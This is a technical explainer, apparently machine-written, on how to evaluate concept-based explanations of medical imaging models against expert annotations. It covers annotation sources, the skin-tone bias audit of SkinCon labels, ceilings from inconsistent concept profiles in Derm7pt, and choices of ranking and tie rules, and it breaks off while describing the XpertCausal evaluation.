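# Measuring how well a model's concept explanations match expert annotations: precision, recall and rank metrics at top-k

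## Concept explanations and the expert labels they are compared with

A concept-based explanation explains a machine-learning model's output by listing features that people already have names for. An image classifier that labels a photograph as psoriasis computes on pixel values, which a dermatologist can't interpret, but a concept-based explanation of that label might list "plaque, scale, erythema" (a raised flat area of skin, flaking, redness), which are words dermatologists use to describe skin. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. In several of these studies, concept-based explanations were associated with better results on both subjective and objective measures, though the reviewers judge the evidence methodologically fragile.

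*ReCAP* (2026), a study of systems that acquire concepts one after another to reach a diagnosis, found that a correct diagnosis does not imply a reliable explanation. Evaluators therefore score the model's list of concepts separately from its diagnosis, often by comparing the list with the concepts that experts marked for the same case. How much this comparison can show depends on where the list came from and what the evaluator asked the experts.

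### Concepts and vocabularies

A concept is a human-named feature of a case, such as "ulcer" or "enlarged heart", that can be present or absent. A model's concept vocabulary is the fixed list of N concepts that it can output. *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul et al., 2023) is a much-used example for skin disease. Two dermatologists chose its 48 concepts from the terms clinicians use for skin lesions, and dermatologists then annotated 3,230 images with them. Only 22 of the concepts appear in at least 50 images, so more than half the vocabulary is rare.

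Some features have more than two possible values. In Derm7pt, another skin dataset whose concepts *CBVLM* (2025) lists, a "pigment network" can be absent, typical or atypical. Anyone scoring such a feature as present or absent has to decide which values count as present. Explanations are also limited to the features in the vocabulary. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review, notes that fixed concept sets may miss patterns that combine several features.

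### Three kinds of system

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has a built-in explanation because it first predicts concepts from the image and then predicts the diagnosis from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained one to grade the severity of arthritis from knee X-rays. Its first stage estimates ten features that radiologists had graded, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and its second stage uses those ten numbers to predict severity. On this task, the CBM was at least as accurate as a standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 compared with 0.441. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that one number, and the grade changes accordingly. The drawback is that the original design requires concept labels for every training image.

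Post-hoc methods start from a finished classifier and leave it as it is. The best-known is TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced. It works in steps:

1. An analyst collects images that show a concept (stripes, say) and a set of random images.
2. The analyst runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the network's internal numbers, at one layer.
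3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, v, represents the concept.
4. For a given image, the method computes how fast the score h for a class ("zebra") rises as the activations move in that direction. In symbols, the sensitivity is S = ∇h · v.

The published TCAV score is the share of images in a class for which S is positive. Because the score describes a whole class, a list for a single patient has to come from the individual values of S. The third step produces a direction for any set of images, even if they have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random images and keep only concepts whose scores are consistent. *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification* (2024) applied the same kind of check with 20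 sets of negative images per concept.

The post-hoc concept bottleneck model is a hybrid that freezes a trained network, learns a projection from its activations to concept scores, and fits a small new classifier on those scores. Strictly speaking, its explanations are about the new classifier rather than the original one. The concept labels for the projection usually come from another dataset or from a model that matches images with text, and accuracy on the diagnosis does not show that these labels are correct. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that random projections, whose "concepts" mean nothing, can reach competitive accuracy.

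The remaining approach decomposes an image embedding, the vector of numbers a network uses to represent an image. CLIP places images and text in a shared space, so that a photograph of a dog lies near the word "dog". *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) uses this space to write an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word embeddings. If z is the image embedding and C contains the embeddings of the vocabulary, the method looks for non-negative weights w that minimize ‖z − Cw‖² + λ‖w‖₁. The first term keeps the sum close to z, and the second keeps the number of concepts small, with λ setting its strength. The vocabulary has 15,000 words and two-word phrases, of which Bhalla and colleagues recommend keeping roughly 10 to 30 per image.

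Such a decomposition contains no diagnosis. As *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out, SpLiCE interprets CLIP's representation of an image, and its weights do not feed a classifier. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) connect the two for pathology slides. They decompose the slide embedding into 989 pathology terms and, because their classifier is linear, can calculate how much each term adds to the predicted class. Keeping the list of terms short greatly improved the resulting descriptions of eleven disease classes, which they scored from 0 to 1 for agreement with references curated by pathologists. Simple similarity between tissue and terms scored 0.11, no better than random terms at 0.09, while the sparse decomposition scored 0.50.

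### Present, important, used

Comparing any of these lists with expert labels tends to merge three questions:

- Is the concept present in the case?
- Does the expert think it matters for the diagnosis?
- Did the model use it?

In *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026) have separate data on presence, importance and use. For presence, they searched radiologists' reports for phrases that correspond to 11 findings. For importance, a radiologist rated the link between each finding and each of six diagnostic labels as strong, weak or none. An enlarged heart was rated as strongly linked to cardiac failure and not linked to pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), so it can be visible on the X-ray of a patient with pneumothorax without being relevant to that diagnosis. For use, they calculated how much each finding contributed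 to their model's output.

One case shows how easily the presence of a finding can be confused with a model's use of it. A report mentions a hilar mass, a growth where the airways and vessels enter the lung, which translates into two concepts: "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum". XpertXAI, an earlier system, and the newer XpertCausal both predicted suspicious malignancy. XpertXAI listed "mass" and "opacities", while XpertCausal listed "mass" and "irregular hilum/mediastinum", which matches the report exactly. But XpertXAI lists the findings with the highest predicted probability of being present, whereas XpertCausal lists those that contributed most to its prediction. The report records only which findings are present. If XpertCausal had left out the irregular hilum because it contributed little to the prediction, its list would have scored worse while still describing the model accurately.

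Within a single model, too, a concept can be detected strongly but contribute little to the prediction. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, stress that a concept's score is not its importance, because the final layer multiplies each score by a weight. Suppose "scale" has a score of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1, and "ulcer" has a score of 0.4 and a weight of 2. The model detects scale more confidently, but scale adds 0.09 to the score for the diagnosis, while ulcer adds 0.8.

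Expert labels can show, with some error, whether a concept is present in an image. They can show how important it is only if the experts were asked to judge importance, since ticking every visible feature does not rank them. They cannot show whether a model uses the concept, because looking at a patient's skin reveals nothing about a computation inside a network. A missing tick may mean that the feature was absent or that nobody recorded it. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* (2026) looks at images for which SkinCon marks a concept absent, and treats the label as a potential omission if a caption checked by dermatologists mentions the concept.

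*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model computed to reach its output. Agreement with expert labels is evidence about plausibility, but establishing faithfulness requires separate evidence.

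Papers use the word "faithful" in different senses. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept projection faithful when its scores match the concepts present in the image. Rafferty and colleagues use the heading "graph faithfulness" for a comparison of their model's learned links with the radiologist's table, which concerns the importance of concepts. Only Jacovi and Goldberg's sense concerns what the model used.

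### Why this looks like document search

Concept explanations resemble search results. A search engine ranks a collection of documents for a query, and a good one places the documents that assessors marked as relevant near the top. For a concept explanation, the case corresponds to the query and the vocabulary to the collection. Sorting the vocabulary by the score that the explanation gives each concept produces the ranked list. The concepts that experts marked for the case form its expert label set, which corresponds to the relevant documents, and g is the number of concepts in that set.

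Evaluators can therefore use long-established measures from search research. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) does so for clinical text by hiding a medical term in a discharge summary, ranking 5,317 candidate concepts for the gap, and reporting how near the top the correct one appears. Each query in that task has exactly one correct answer, but a medical image often has several marked concepts, and their number varies from case to case, which complicates the scoring.

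The order of the concepts matters because people read from the top. In *Retrieval Evaluation*, Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto note that search users do not receive all the results at once but work their way down the list. Designers of explanations usually cut the list off after the first k concepts, called the top-k. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) describe XpertXAI, which gives the user two concepts. Bhalla and colleagues show seven in their figures, although the full decompositions contain up to 20.

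Experimental evidence supports short lists. For *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people online and asked those who saw concept explanations to identify which of the listed concepts were present in photographs. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts and 56.8% when it had 32, while the median time per image rose from 17.4 to 46.2 seconds. Most participants (82%) preferred lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. They were members of the public looking at everyday scenes, so the figures may not apply to a dermatologist who has used the vocabulary for years, although a busy clinician is still unlikely to want to read 48 lines per patient.

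### Three invented cases

A small invented example illustrates the data an evaluator uses. The vocabulary has 12 skin concepts (N = 12): plaque, scale, erythema, ulcer, papule, hyperpigmentation, nodule, pustule, crust, erosion, atrophy and scar. A papule is a small raised bump, and hyperpigmentation is a darkening of the skin. For each of three images, experts marked the concepts they saw, and the model ranked all 12.

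| Image | Concepts the experts marked | Number marked (g) | Rank of each in the model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | plaque, scale, erythema | 3 | plaque 1, scale 4, erythema 9 |
| B | ulcer | 1 | ulcer 2 |
| C | papule, hyperpigmentation | 2 | papule 3, hyperpigmentation 12 |

In image A, the model ranked plaque first, scale fourth and erythema ninth, and the other nine concepts were ones the experts had not marked. In image B, it ranked an unmarked concept above ulcer. In image C, the experts had marked papule and hyperpigmentation, which the model ranked third and last. A clinician who saw only the top three concepts for each image would find plaque, ulcer and papule among them, but could not tell that scale had ranked fourth or that hyperpigmentation had ranked last.

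## Preparing the expert annotations

An alignment score is any measure of how well a model's ranked list agrees with the expert label set. Any disagreement lowers the model's score, even if the expert was wrong. In the three invented cases, the experts' marks were assumed to be correct. Real marks come from experts ticking concepts on images, from phrases in reports that doctors wrote for other purposes, or from descriptions of what a disease usually looks like. These sources support different claims, largely because an unmarked concept means something different in each.

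### Experts who mark the images

SkinCon uses the simplest arrangement. Daneshjou and colleagues gave a dermatologist a list of 48 concepts, and the dermatologist ticked those visible in each image. An unticked concept may therefore be absent from the image, or the dermatologist may have missed it.

Daneshjou and colleagues checked the labels twice. In the first check, another dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 1,056 of the 1,082 marks (97.6%). The reviewer saw only the concepts already marked, so this check could catch wrong marks but not missing ones. In the second, two dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because images in the first check had only about 3.3 marks each, out of 48 possible. If the 94% counts every concept on every image, a person who marked nothing would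 have reached about 93%.

*DermaCon-IN* (Madarkar, Madarkar and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,450 photographs from about 3,000 outpatients in South India. Four dermatologists divided the images among themselves and labelled them with 47 descriptors of skin lesions. A colleague then re-examined a random 10–15% of each batch, and a third expert settled disputes. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.84.

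Derm7pt explicitly records when a feature is absent. It contains 1,011 cases photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. Each case has a value for each of the seven features on a melanoma checklist, and "absent" is one of the values. An absence is therefore a recorded judgement, although it can be wrong.

Merging datasets can also leave some concepts unannotated. *Multi-Dataset Diagnostic Utility of Clinical Visual Concepts in AI Systems for Dermatology* (Wermelinger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) mapped four skin datasets onto SkinCon's 48 concepts, which gave 20,411 records. In the merged data, no DermaCon-IN image has the concept "blue" or "sclerosis" (hardened skin), because neither term is among DermaCon-IN's 47 descriptors. An evaluator should leave such concepts out of the vocabulary for those images. Otherwise a model that correctly reports a blue lesion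 is penalized for a missing annotation.

### Phrases from radiology reports

Hospitals already hold millions of radiology reports, and software can extract concepts from them cheaply. But radiologists write these reports to answer another doctor's question, and they leave out much of what they see.

*Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (Olatunji, Yao and colleagues, 2019) compared two sets of labels for 1,000 chest X-rays, one from radiologists who read the images and the other from a different group who read the reports. The image readers found 121 enlarged hearts, and the report readers found 37. The report readers labelled only about one in nine of the enlarged hearts that the image readers found. Most disagreements concerned findings that called for no action, such as a known device, an unchanged abnormality or ordinary wear in an elderly patient's spine.

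Reports also contain findings that an image reader would not mark. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared report labels with image labels on 500 chest X-ray studies. In 65 studies, the report label was positive for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and the image label was negative. The radiologists who wrote the reports had earlier films, so they could write that an effusion had "decreased" when little of it was still visible.

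Some of the disagreement came from the labelling rules. The report readers had instructions to mark only the most specific condition and leave its parent blank, while the image readers judged every condition separately. For "enlarged cardiomediastinum", the parent of "enlarged heart", 223 of the 500 studies were positive by image and negative by report. The report readers also saw only the summary section, so they missed findings the radiologist described elsewhere.

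Two radiologists who see the same things may also write different reports. In *Reporting Practice Matters*, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite reference reports in other styles. Radiologists checked 480 of the rewritten reports and judged that 98.8% would lead to the same clinical decisions as the originals. Yet when Jeong and colleagues cut the reference reports down to the main abnormal findings, one of nine report-writing models rose from third place to first on a standard metric, even though the models' outputs had not changed.

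A concept that a report doesn't mention may be absent, not worth mentioning, or covered by a more specific term. Explicit denials ("no pleural effusion") are stronger evidence of absence, but labellers do not always distinguish them from concepts left unmentioned. *CLEAR* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a widely used set of report labels with a radiologist and found the distinction between "negative" and "unmentioned" vague. Image captions have the same weakness, and Wermelinger and colleagues warn that extraction from captions tends to turn unmentioned features into negative findings.

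Agreement with report labels is best read as agreement with what a radiologist chose to communicate. These labels reflect importance more closely than a checklist does, but they are not importance ratings, since a radiologist may omit a relevant finding that the referring doctor already knows about.

### Descriptions of a whole disease

The method that takes the least expert time gives every image of a disease the same concepts. An expert lists "plaque, scale, erythema" once for psoriasis, and every psoriasis image gets all three. An image still gets "scale" if treatment has cleared the patient's scale, and it does not get "ulcer" even if it shows an ulcer, because ulcers are unusual in psoriasis. A missing concept means only that the feature is not typical of the disease. Madarkar and colleagues rejected this approach for DermaCon-IN because lesions vary between patients, body regions and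 skin types.

Agreement with such labels shows that the model's list matches the concepts typical of the disease. A model can achieve this by recognising the disease and producing the standard list, whatever the image contains.

Labels that appear to describe a single image can also include knowledge about the disease. In *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*, Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) generated image descriptions by giving a model the image, the marked concepts, the diagnosis and a clinical guideline. They used the descriptions for training, where the extra knowledge may help. If the same descriptions were used as a reference for scoring, they would mix what is visible in the image with what is expected from the diagnosis.

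| Source of the labels | What the expert did | What an unmarked concept can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist (SkinCon, DermaCon-IN) | Ticked the concepts visible in the image | Absent, overlooked, or missing from the checklist |
| A value for every feature (Derm7pt) | Chose a value, with "absent" as an option | Absent in the annotator's judgement |
| Radiology report | Wrote to another doctor | Absent, not worth mentioning, or covered by another term |
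| Description of a disease | Listed typical features | Not typical of the disease |

### What to settle before scoring

An evaluator who collects new labels first has to decide what to ask annotators. Asking "Which of these concepts can you see?" produces presence labels, while asking "Which of these support your diagnosis?" produces importance labels and probably shorter lists. The instructions should also state whether to mark a general concept when a more specific one applies, and whether annotators may see the diagnosis or the patient's history. The radiologists who labelled the images in Jain and colleagues' comparison saw neither reports nor patient records, so they based their labels on the images. If the evaluator needs to know which concepts are absent, the form needs "present", "absent" and "cannot tell" options for every concept, which is slow to complete with a vocabulary of 48.

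The next decision is how many annotators to use. With one, there is no way to estimate how often the labels are wrong. Two annotators reveal disagreements, but settling them by vote takes a third. Jiang and colleagues had three radiologists label each report independently, took the majority label, and resolved the remaining disagreements by discussion. If money is short, several annotators can label a random subset and one can label the rest.

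With several annotators, the rule for merging their marks changes g, the size of the expert label set. Suppose that three dermatologists labelled image A from the invented example:

| Concept | Dermatologist 1 | Dermatologist 2 | Dermatologist 3 | Share who marked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plaque | yes | yes | yes | 3/3 |
| scale | yes | no | yes | 2/3 |
| erythema | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| crust | no | yes | no | 1/3 |

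The union keeps every concept anyone marked, so g = 4. The majority keeps plaque, scale and erythema, so g = 3, as in the original example. Requiring all three experts to agree leaves only plaque, so g = 1. If the model ranked crust second, its top three would contain two expert-labelled concepts under the union and one under the majority.

The better rule depends on the errors annotators make. Suppose an image shows three of 48 concepts, and each annotator misses a visible concept 30% of the time and wrongly ticks an absent one 2% of the time. If their errors are independent, one annotator produces on average 2.1 correct marks and 0.9 false ones. The union of three annotators has 2.9 correct and 2.6 false marks, and the majority has 2.4 correct and 0.1 false. The union recovers concepts that some annotators missed, but with a long vocabulary it also accumulates false marks. Majority voting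 is therefore the safer default for a long checklist, while the union makes sense if annotators often miss visible concepts but rarely tick absent ones.

A third option is to keep the shares as graded labels, so that scale counts for 2/3. This preserves the disagreement, but a measure that counts hits requires yes-or-no labels, so the evaluator must either choose a cut-off or use the shares as weights. Storing each annotator's marks separately allows any of these options, and also lets the evaluator compare the model's agreement with the experts to the experts' agreement with each other.

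The evaluator also needs a rule for "uncertain" labels. Jiang and colleagues had annotators choose among five grades, from "confidently absent" to "confidently present", then merged the grades into positive, negative and unclear. An evaluator can count an unclear concept as present, count it as absent, or remove it from both the label set and the ranked list for that case. Jain and colleagues calculated the best and worst results that any treatment of the uncertain labels could give. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, agreement between report and image labels ranged from 0.230 to 0.595 on F1, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1. With a range that wide, a single score depends mostly on the rule chosen. The evaluator should fix all these rules before seeing the model's lists, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever rules give the best score.

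### The skin-tone audit of SkinCon

Adding annotators helps only if they make different mistakes. Erythema, for example, is hard for any annotator to see in a photograph of dark skin because pigment masks the redness. *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned* reports an audit of whether SkinCon's labels differ by skin tone for this or other reasons.

The auditors removed near-duplicates from SkinCon's 3,230 images, which left 2,217. Of these, 1,176 showed light skin (types I and II on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale) and 242 showed dark skin (types V and VI). Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because they may contain different diseases. The auditors therefore fitted this model for each concept:

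log-odds(concept marked) = α_d + βD

Here α_d is a separate baseline for each disease d, and D is 1 for dark skin and 0 for light skin. The odds ratio e^β compares the odds of a mark on dark and light skin within the same disease, and a value of 1 means the odds are equal.

For erythema the odds ratio was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.23. At this ratio, if annotators marked erythema on 75% of the light-skin images of a given disease, they would mark it on about 34% of the dark-skin images. Pigment changes had higher odds of being marked on dark skin, with odds ratios of 6.2 for hyperpigmentation and 4.5 for hypopigmentation (lightened skin). Papule and scale, which do not depend on colour, showed no clear difference. The results were similar with the duplicates left in and with a second set of skin-type labels.

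The auditors then trained a concept model on these labels and examined its predictions for images not used in training. They never gave the model the skin type, yet the odds ratio for erythema in its predictions was 0.25. When they converted the predicted probabilities to yes-or-no labels, so that the model marked erythema as often as the annotators did, the ratio was again 0.17.

The last part of the audit tested whether software could find the missing erythema labels. The auditors took 643 images on which SkinCon marks erythema as absent and searched captions that dermatologists had checked. In 188 cases the caption mentioned redness, which made the image a potential omission. They then asked how well three label-error detectors ranked these 188 above the rest:

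- Confident learning flags a label when a model trained without that image gives the label a low probability.
- The training-dynamics method tracks how strongly the model favours the recorded label over the course of training.
- Evidential uncertainty measures how little evidence the model has for its prediction.

For comparison, the auditors used a baseline that scores each image using only its disease. The score is the share of SkinCon images of the same disease that have an erythema mark. If most psoriasis images are marked, an unmarked psoriasis image gets a high score and is considered suspicious.

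| Method | AUC for finding potential erythema omissions |
|---|---|
| Disease only | 0.723 |
| Training dynamics | 0.646 |
| Confident learning | 0.633 |
| Evidential uncertainty | 0.483 |

AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen potential omission above a randomly chosen other image, so random guessing gives 0.5. All three detectors did worse than the baseline, and the intervals for the differences excluded zero.

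Confident learning flagged "erythema present" about three to four times as often on dark skin as on light skin, and "erythema absent" only about half as often. If the low erythema rate on dark skin does reflect omissions, following these flags would have worsened them by removing still more erythema labels.

The most plausible explanation is that SkinCon's annotators missed erythema because it was hard to see, but the audit does not prove this. If they did miss it, then among images not marked for erythema, captions should mention it more often for dark skin than for light skin. The auditors could not confirm this because only 109 images were usable and the interval ran from 0.16 to 1.81. The dermatologists who wrote the captions saw the same photographs and may have missed the same signs. They may also have mentioned redness because the disease usually causes it, which would favour the disease-only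 baseline. The pigment differences may be partly real, since inflammation leaves dark marks more often on darker skin. All the model and detector results come from one concept model trained on one dataset.

### Why a model that learns the omissions scores well

Suppose a psoriasis plaque on dark skin has scale and erythema, but the annotator marked only plaque and scale. A model that has learned the annotators' habit of leaving out erythema ranks plaque and scale first and erythema far down, which matches the labels perfectly. Another model detects the faint redness and ranks plaque, erythema, scale. This list describes the patient better, but erythema counts as an error. Correcting the label would give the second model the higher score.

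Random omissions do less harm to such comparisons. If annotators forget concepts at random, no model can predict which ones they forgot, and every model loses some points. But if annotators miss a sign in one group of patients, a model can learn that pattern from the images. Testing on held-out images does not expose the problem, because the held-out labels have the same pattern. Majority voting does not expose it either if all the annotators work from photographs in which the sign is faint. Detectors that look for label errors where the model disagrees with the annotators also tend to fail, because the model has learned to make the same omissions.

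Under the audit's recommendations, dataset builders should report odds ratios by skin tone for every concept, adjusted for disease, and compare any error detector with the disease-only baseline. Annotation guidelines should describe erythema as it looks on dark skin, where it is often violet or dusky. An evaluator can calculate alignment scores separately for light and dark skin, but equal scores would not rule out bias in the model, since the labels may be worse for one group. Examining some of the patients in person would give a better reference than reading the photographs again.

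### When identical concepts go with different diagnoses

A dataset can also contain images with identical concept annotations but different diagnoses, a problem that careful annotation can't remove. Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro (2026), in *Concept Inconsistency in Dermoscopic Concept Bottleneck Models*, grouped Derm7pt's 1,011 images by their values on the seven checklist features and found 305 distinct combinations, or concept profiles. Fifty of these profiles contained both melanomas and other lesions, and they covered 306 images, or 30.3% of the dataset.

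This limits the accuracy of any classifier that uses only the recorded values, because it must give every image in a profile the same diagnosis. It can classify all 705 images in the consistent profiles correctly. In the other 50 profiles, it does best by choosing each profile's more common diagnosis, which is correct for 226 of the 306 images. Its maximum accuracy is therefore (705 + 226)/1,011, or 92.1%. Always answering "not melanoma" would give an accuracy of 75.1%.

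Nápoles and colleagues apply the ceiling to every CBM with hard concepts, meaning one that passes on a definite value for each feature, such as "absent" or "irregular", rather than a probability. However, the proof covers only models whose concept values match the experts'. A hard CBM predicts its own values, so it could separate two images that the experts described identically by describing at least one of them differently. On this dataset, a hard CBM can diagnose more than 92.1% of the cases correctly only if it disagrees with the experts' concept labels somewhere.

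The result implies that the seven features, as recorded, are too coarse to separate melanoma from other lesions. The problem is worst for melanomas, the most important class to identify, with 136 of the 252 (54%) in conflicting profiles. More features or finer values might separate some of these melanomas from other lesions.

The labels in those profiles are not necessarily wrong, since a melanoma and a harmless mole can have the same seven correct values. Nápoles and colleagues do describe one suspicious pair, a melanoma and a seborrhoeic keratosis (a benign growth) for which the only recorded feature is hairpin-shaped blood vessels. They think the photographs may show different vessels and pigmentation, but note that dermatologists would have to confirm this. They also interpret the average share of minority diagnoses in the conflicting profiles, 0.31, as a sign of genuine ambiguity, because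 a few stray labels should produce shares below 0.2. That argument is weak for small profiles, because a conflicting profile with two images always has a share of 0.5, and a share below 0.2 requires at least six images.

Consistency is no proof of correct labels either. A profile with a single image cannot conflict with anything, however badly someone annotated it.

For training, Nápoles and colleagues suggest re-annotating, adding concepts or removing the conflicting images, and they release a filtered version of the dataset with 705 images. An evaluator measuring alignment has little reason to use that version, because a ranked list can be compared with the experts' marks even when the marks don't determine the diagnosis. The filter also discards more than half of the melanomas.

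## Producing the model's ranked list and matching it to the experts' terms

Once the expert label sets are fixed, the evaluator needs the model's ranking of the vocabulary for every case, because precision, recall and the rank metrics all score that ranking. One model can rank the vocabulary in several ways for the same image, so the evaluator has to state which number determines the order. The evaluator also has to state when a listed concept counts as a match for one the experts marked.

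### What to rank by

The simplest choice is predicted probability, the model's estimate that a concept is present in the image.

Another option is to rank concepts by the weight the final layer gives each one for a diagnosis. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses these weights to show how a model separates similar classes. For example, oranges and lemons both have a large weight for "citrus fruit" but differ in their weights for colours. The weights don't depend on the image, so every image with the same predicted diagnosis gets the same list, much like a textbook description of the disease.

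A concept's contribution is its weight times its score, or activation, in this image. In *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), the score for a diagnosis y is the sum of the contributions plus a constant:

score_y = b_y + Σ_c w_{y,c} · (a_c − μ_c)/σ_c

Here a_c is the activation of concept c, μ_c and σ_c are its mean and standard deviation over the training images, w_{y,c} is its weight, and b_y is the constant. Standardizing the activations puts concepts with different ranges on a common scale.

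The last option is to remove a concept and record how much the output changes. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with a photograph that their model had misclassified as a poke bonnet, a type of hat. When they changed the activation of "a hat" from 2.70 to 0, the model correctly predicted "strainer". *CE-FAM* (2025) instead masks parts of the network's internal feature maps and measures the drop in the class score. Removal can also test faithfulness, but here it is used only to rank the concepts.

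With a linear classifier, setting a standardized activation to 0 changes the score by that concept's contribution, so both rules give the same list. With a decision tree the lists can differ, because removing one concept may change nothing if another leads to the same branch. The evaluator also has to define "removed", because 0 on a standardized scale means the concept is at its training average, not that it is absent.

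Suppose a linear model diagnoses psoriasis from the unstandardized probabilities below, and the experts marked plaque and erythema.

| Concept | Probability | Weight for psoriasis | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| plaque | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| erythema | 0.80 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| scale | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| ulcer | 0.30 | −2.0 | −0.60 |
| pustule | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.09 |

For the same model and image, ranking concepts by probability puts plaque and erythema in the top two, which gives two hits. Ranking by contribution puts scale and plaque there, which gives one hit, and ranking by weight puts pustule and scale there, which gives none. The contribution list scores worse than the probability list even though it describes the diagnosis better.

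Concepts should be ranked by probability if the expert labels record what is visible, and by contribution if they record what matters to the diagnosis. A contribution is measured for a particular diagnosis, normally the one the model predicted. If that diagnosis is wrong, contributions to the correct one describe a decision the model did not make.

### Concepts that count against a diagnosis

In the example, ulcer lowers the score for psoriasis by 0.60. Sorting by signed contribution puts it last, while sorting by absolute size puts it second, behind scale, so the top two contain no hits. Researchers use both conventions. XCBs, a bottleneck model that Rafferty and colleagues compared with XpertXAI, lists the five concepts with the largest absolute values.

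Large negative contributions can be informative. In *CE-FAM*, "yellow" counts strongly against the indigo bunting, a blue bird, because yellow is a trait of the goldfinch. But an evaluator who compares only concept names would treat "yellow" as a claim that the bird is yellow.

Standardization creates a related problem with absent concepts. Suppose the probability of ulcer is 0.02, its training average is 0.10 and its standard deviation is 0.20. The standardized activation is −0.4, and multiplying by the weight of −2 gives a contribution of +0.8, so the absence of an ulcer supports psoriasis. Oikarinen and colleagues print such entries with "NOT" in front. In their bird model, for example, the absence of "a rosy breast" supported the prediction of a red-headed woodpecker. If the evaluator's script drops the "NOT", the list will wrongly show the concept's presence as support for the prediction.

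If the experts recorded absences explicitly, as in Derm7pt, the evaluator can match "NOT ulcer" to a recorded absence. With an ordinary checklist, it is safer to rank only the concepts that the model detects and that support the diagnosis, and to report the others separately.

How often this matters depends on the model. *VLG-CBM* (2024) suggests that negative contributions come mainly from dense final layers, which give every concept a weight for every diagnosis, while sparse layers keep mostly supporting concepts. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports that in two bird classifiers, concepts predicted to be absent often had positive relevance and those predicted to be present had negative relevance, for reasons that are still unclear. For such a model, a list sorted by signed relevance would begin with features the bird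 doesn't have.

### Ties and near-ties

Sparse methods give many concepts a score of exactly zero. Oikarinen and colleagues' bird model has 211 concepts but only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per species. If 30 concepts contribute positively to a prediction and the other 181 contribute nothing, an expert-labelled concept with a score of zero could have any rank from 31 to 211.

Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020), in *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, reviewed evaluation code for programs that rank candidate facts and found four conventions:

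- The optimistic rank places the correct item first among its equals (31 in this example).
- The pessimistic rank places it last (211).
- The non-deterministic rank is whatever position the sorting routine happens to produce.
- The realistic rank is the average of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks (121).

Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank. Under the optimistic rule, a model that gives every concept the same score gets rank 1 for all of them. Under the non-deterministic rule, ranks can depend on the order of the input file, so common concepts may rank higher if the vocabulary lists them first.

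The evaluator can average a top-k metric over all orderings of the tied concepts. If three concepts tie for ranks 2 to 4 and k is 3, two of them fit in the list, so each counts as two-thirds of an entry. An expert-labelled concept among them adds two-thirds of a hit.

Near-ties are harder to notice. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) compares concept rankings before and after adding noise, blur and other corruptions to images. One of the three models it tests has nearly equal activations across 2,048 concepts. On a photograph of a cockatoo, deleting random pixels lowered the top concept's activation by only 0.00008, but its standardized value fell from 4.4 to 1.6 and the prediction changed to an egret.

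At the harshest corruption level, the top concept changed in 82–91% of the general photographs, depending on the model. These images were badly damaged, so an evaluator can't use the figures to predict how much a list would change between two ordinary photographs of the same lesion. The evaluator can measure that by ranking the concepts again on slightly altered copies of a photograph. Scores should also be kept at full precision, since rounding turns near-ties into exact ties.

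### XpertCausal and the choice of ranking rule

Rafferty and colleagues evaluated XpertCausal using 40,083 chest X-rays and their reports from MIMIC-CXR, a public hospital dataset, and reserved a tenth of the pairs for testing. The labels are the 11 findings taken from the reports. One network estimates the probability of each concept, and three diagnostic models use its output. The network's AUROC (the AUC measure) averages 0.80 across concepts, ranging from 0.72 for consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid or other material) to 0.91 for "unremarkable".

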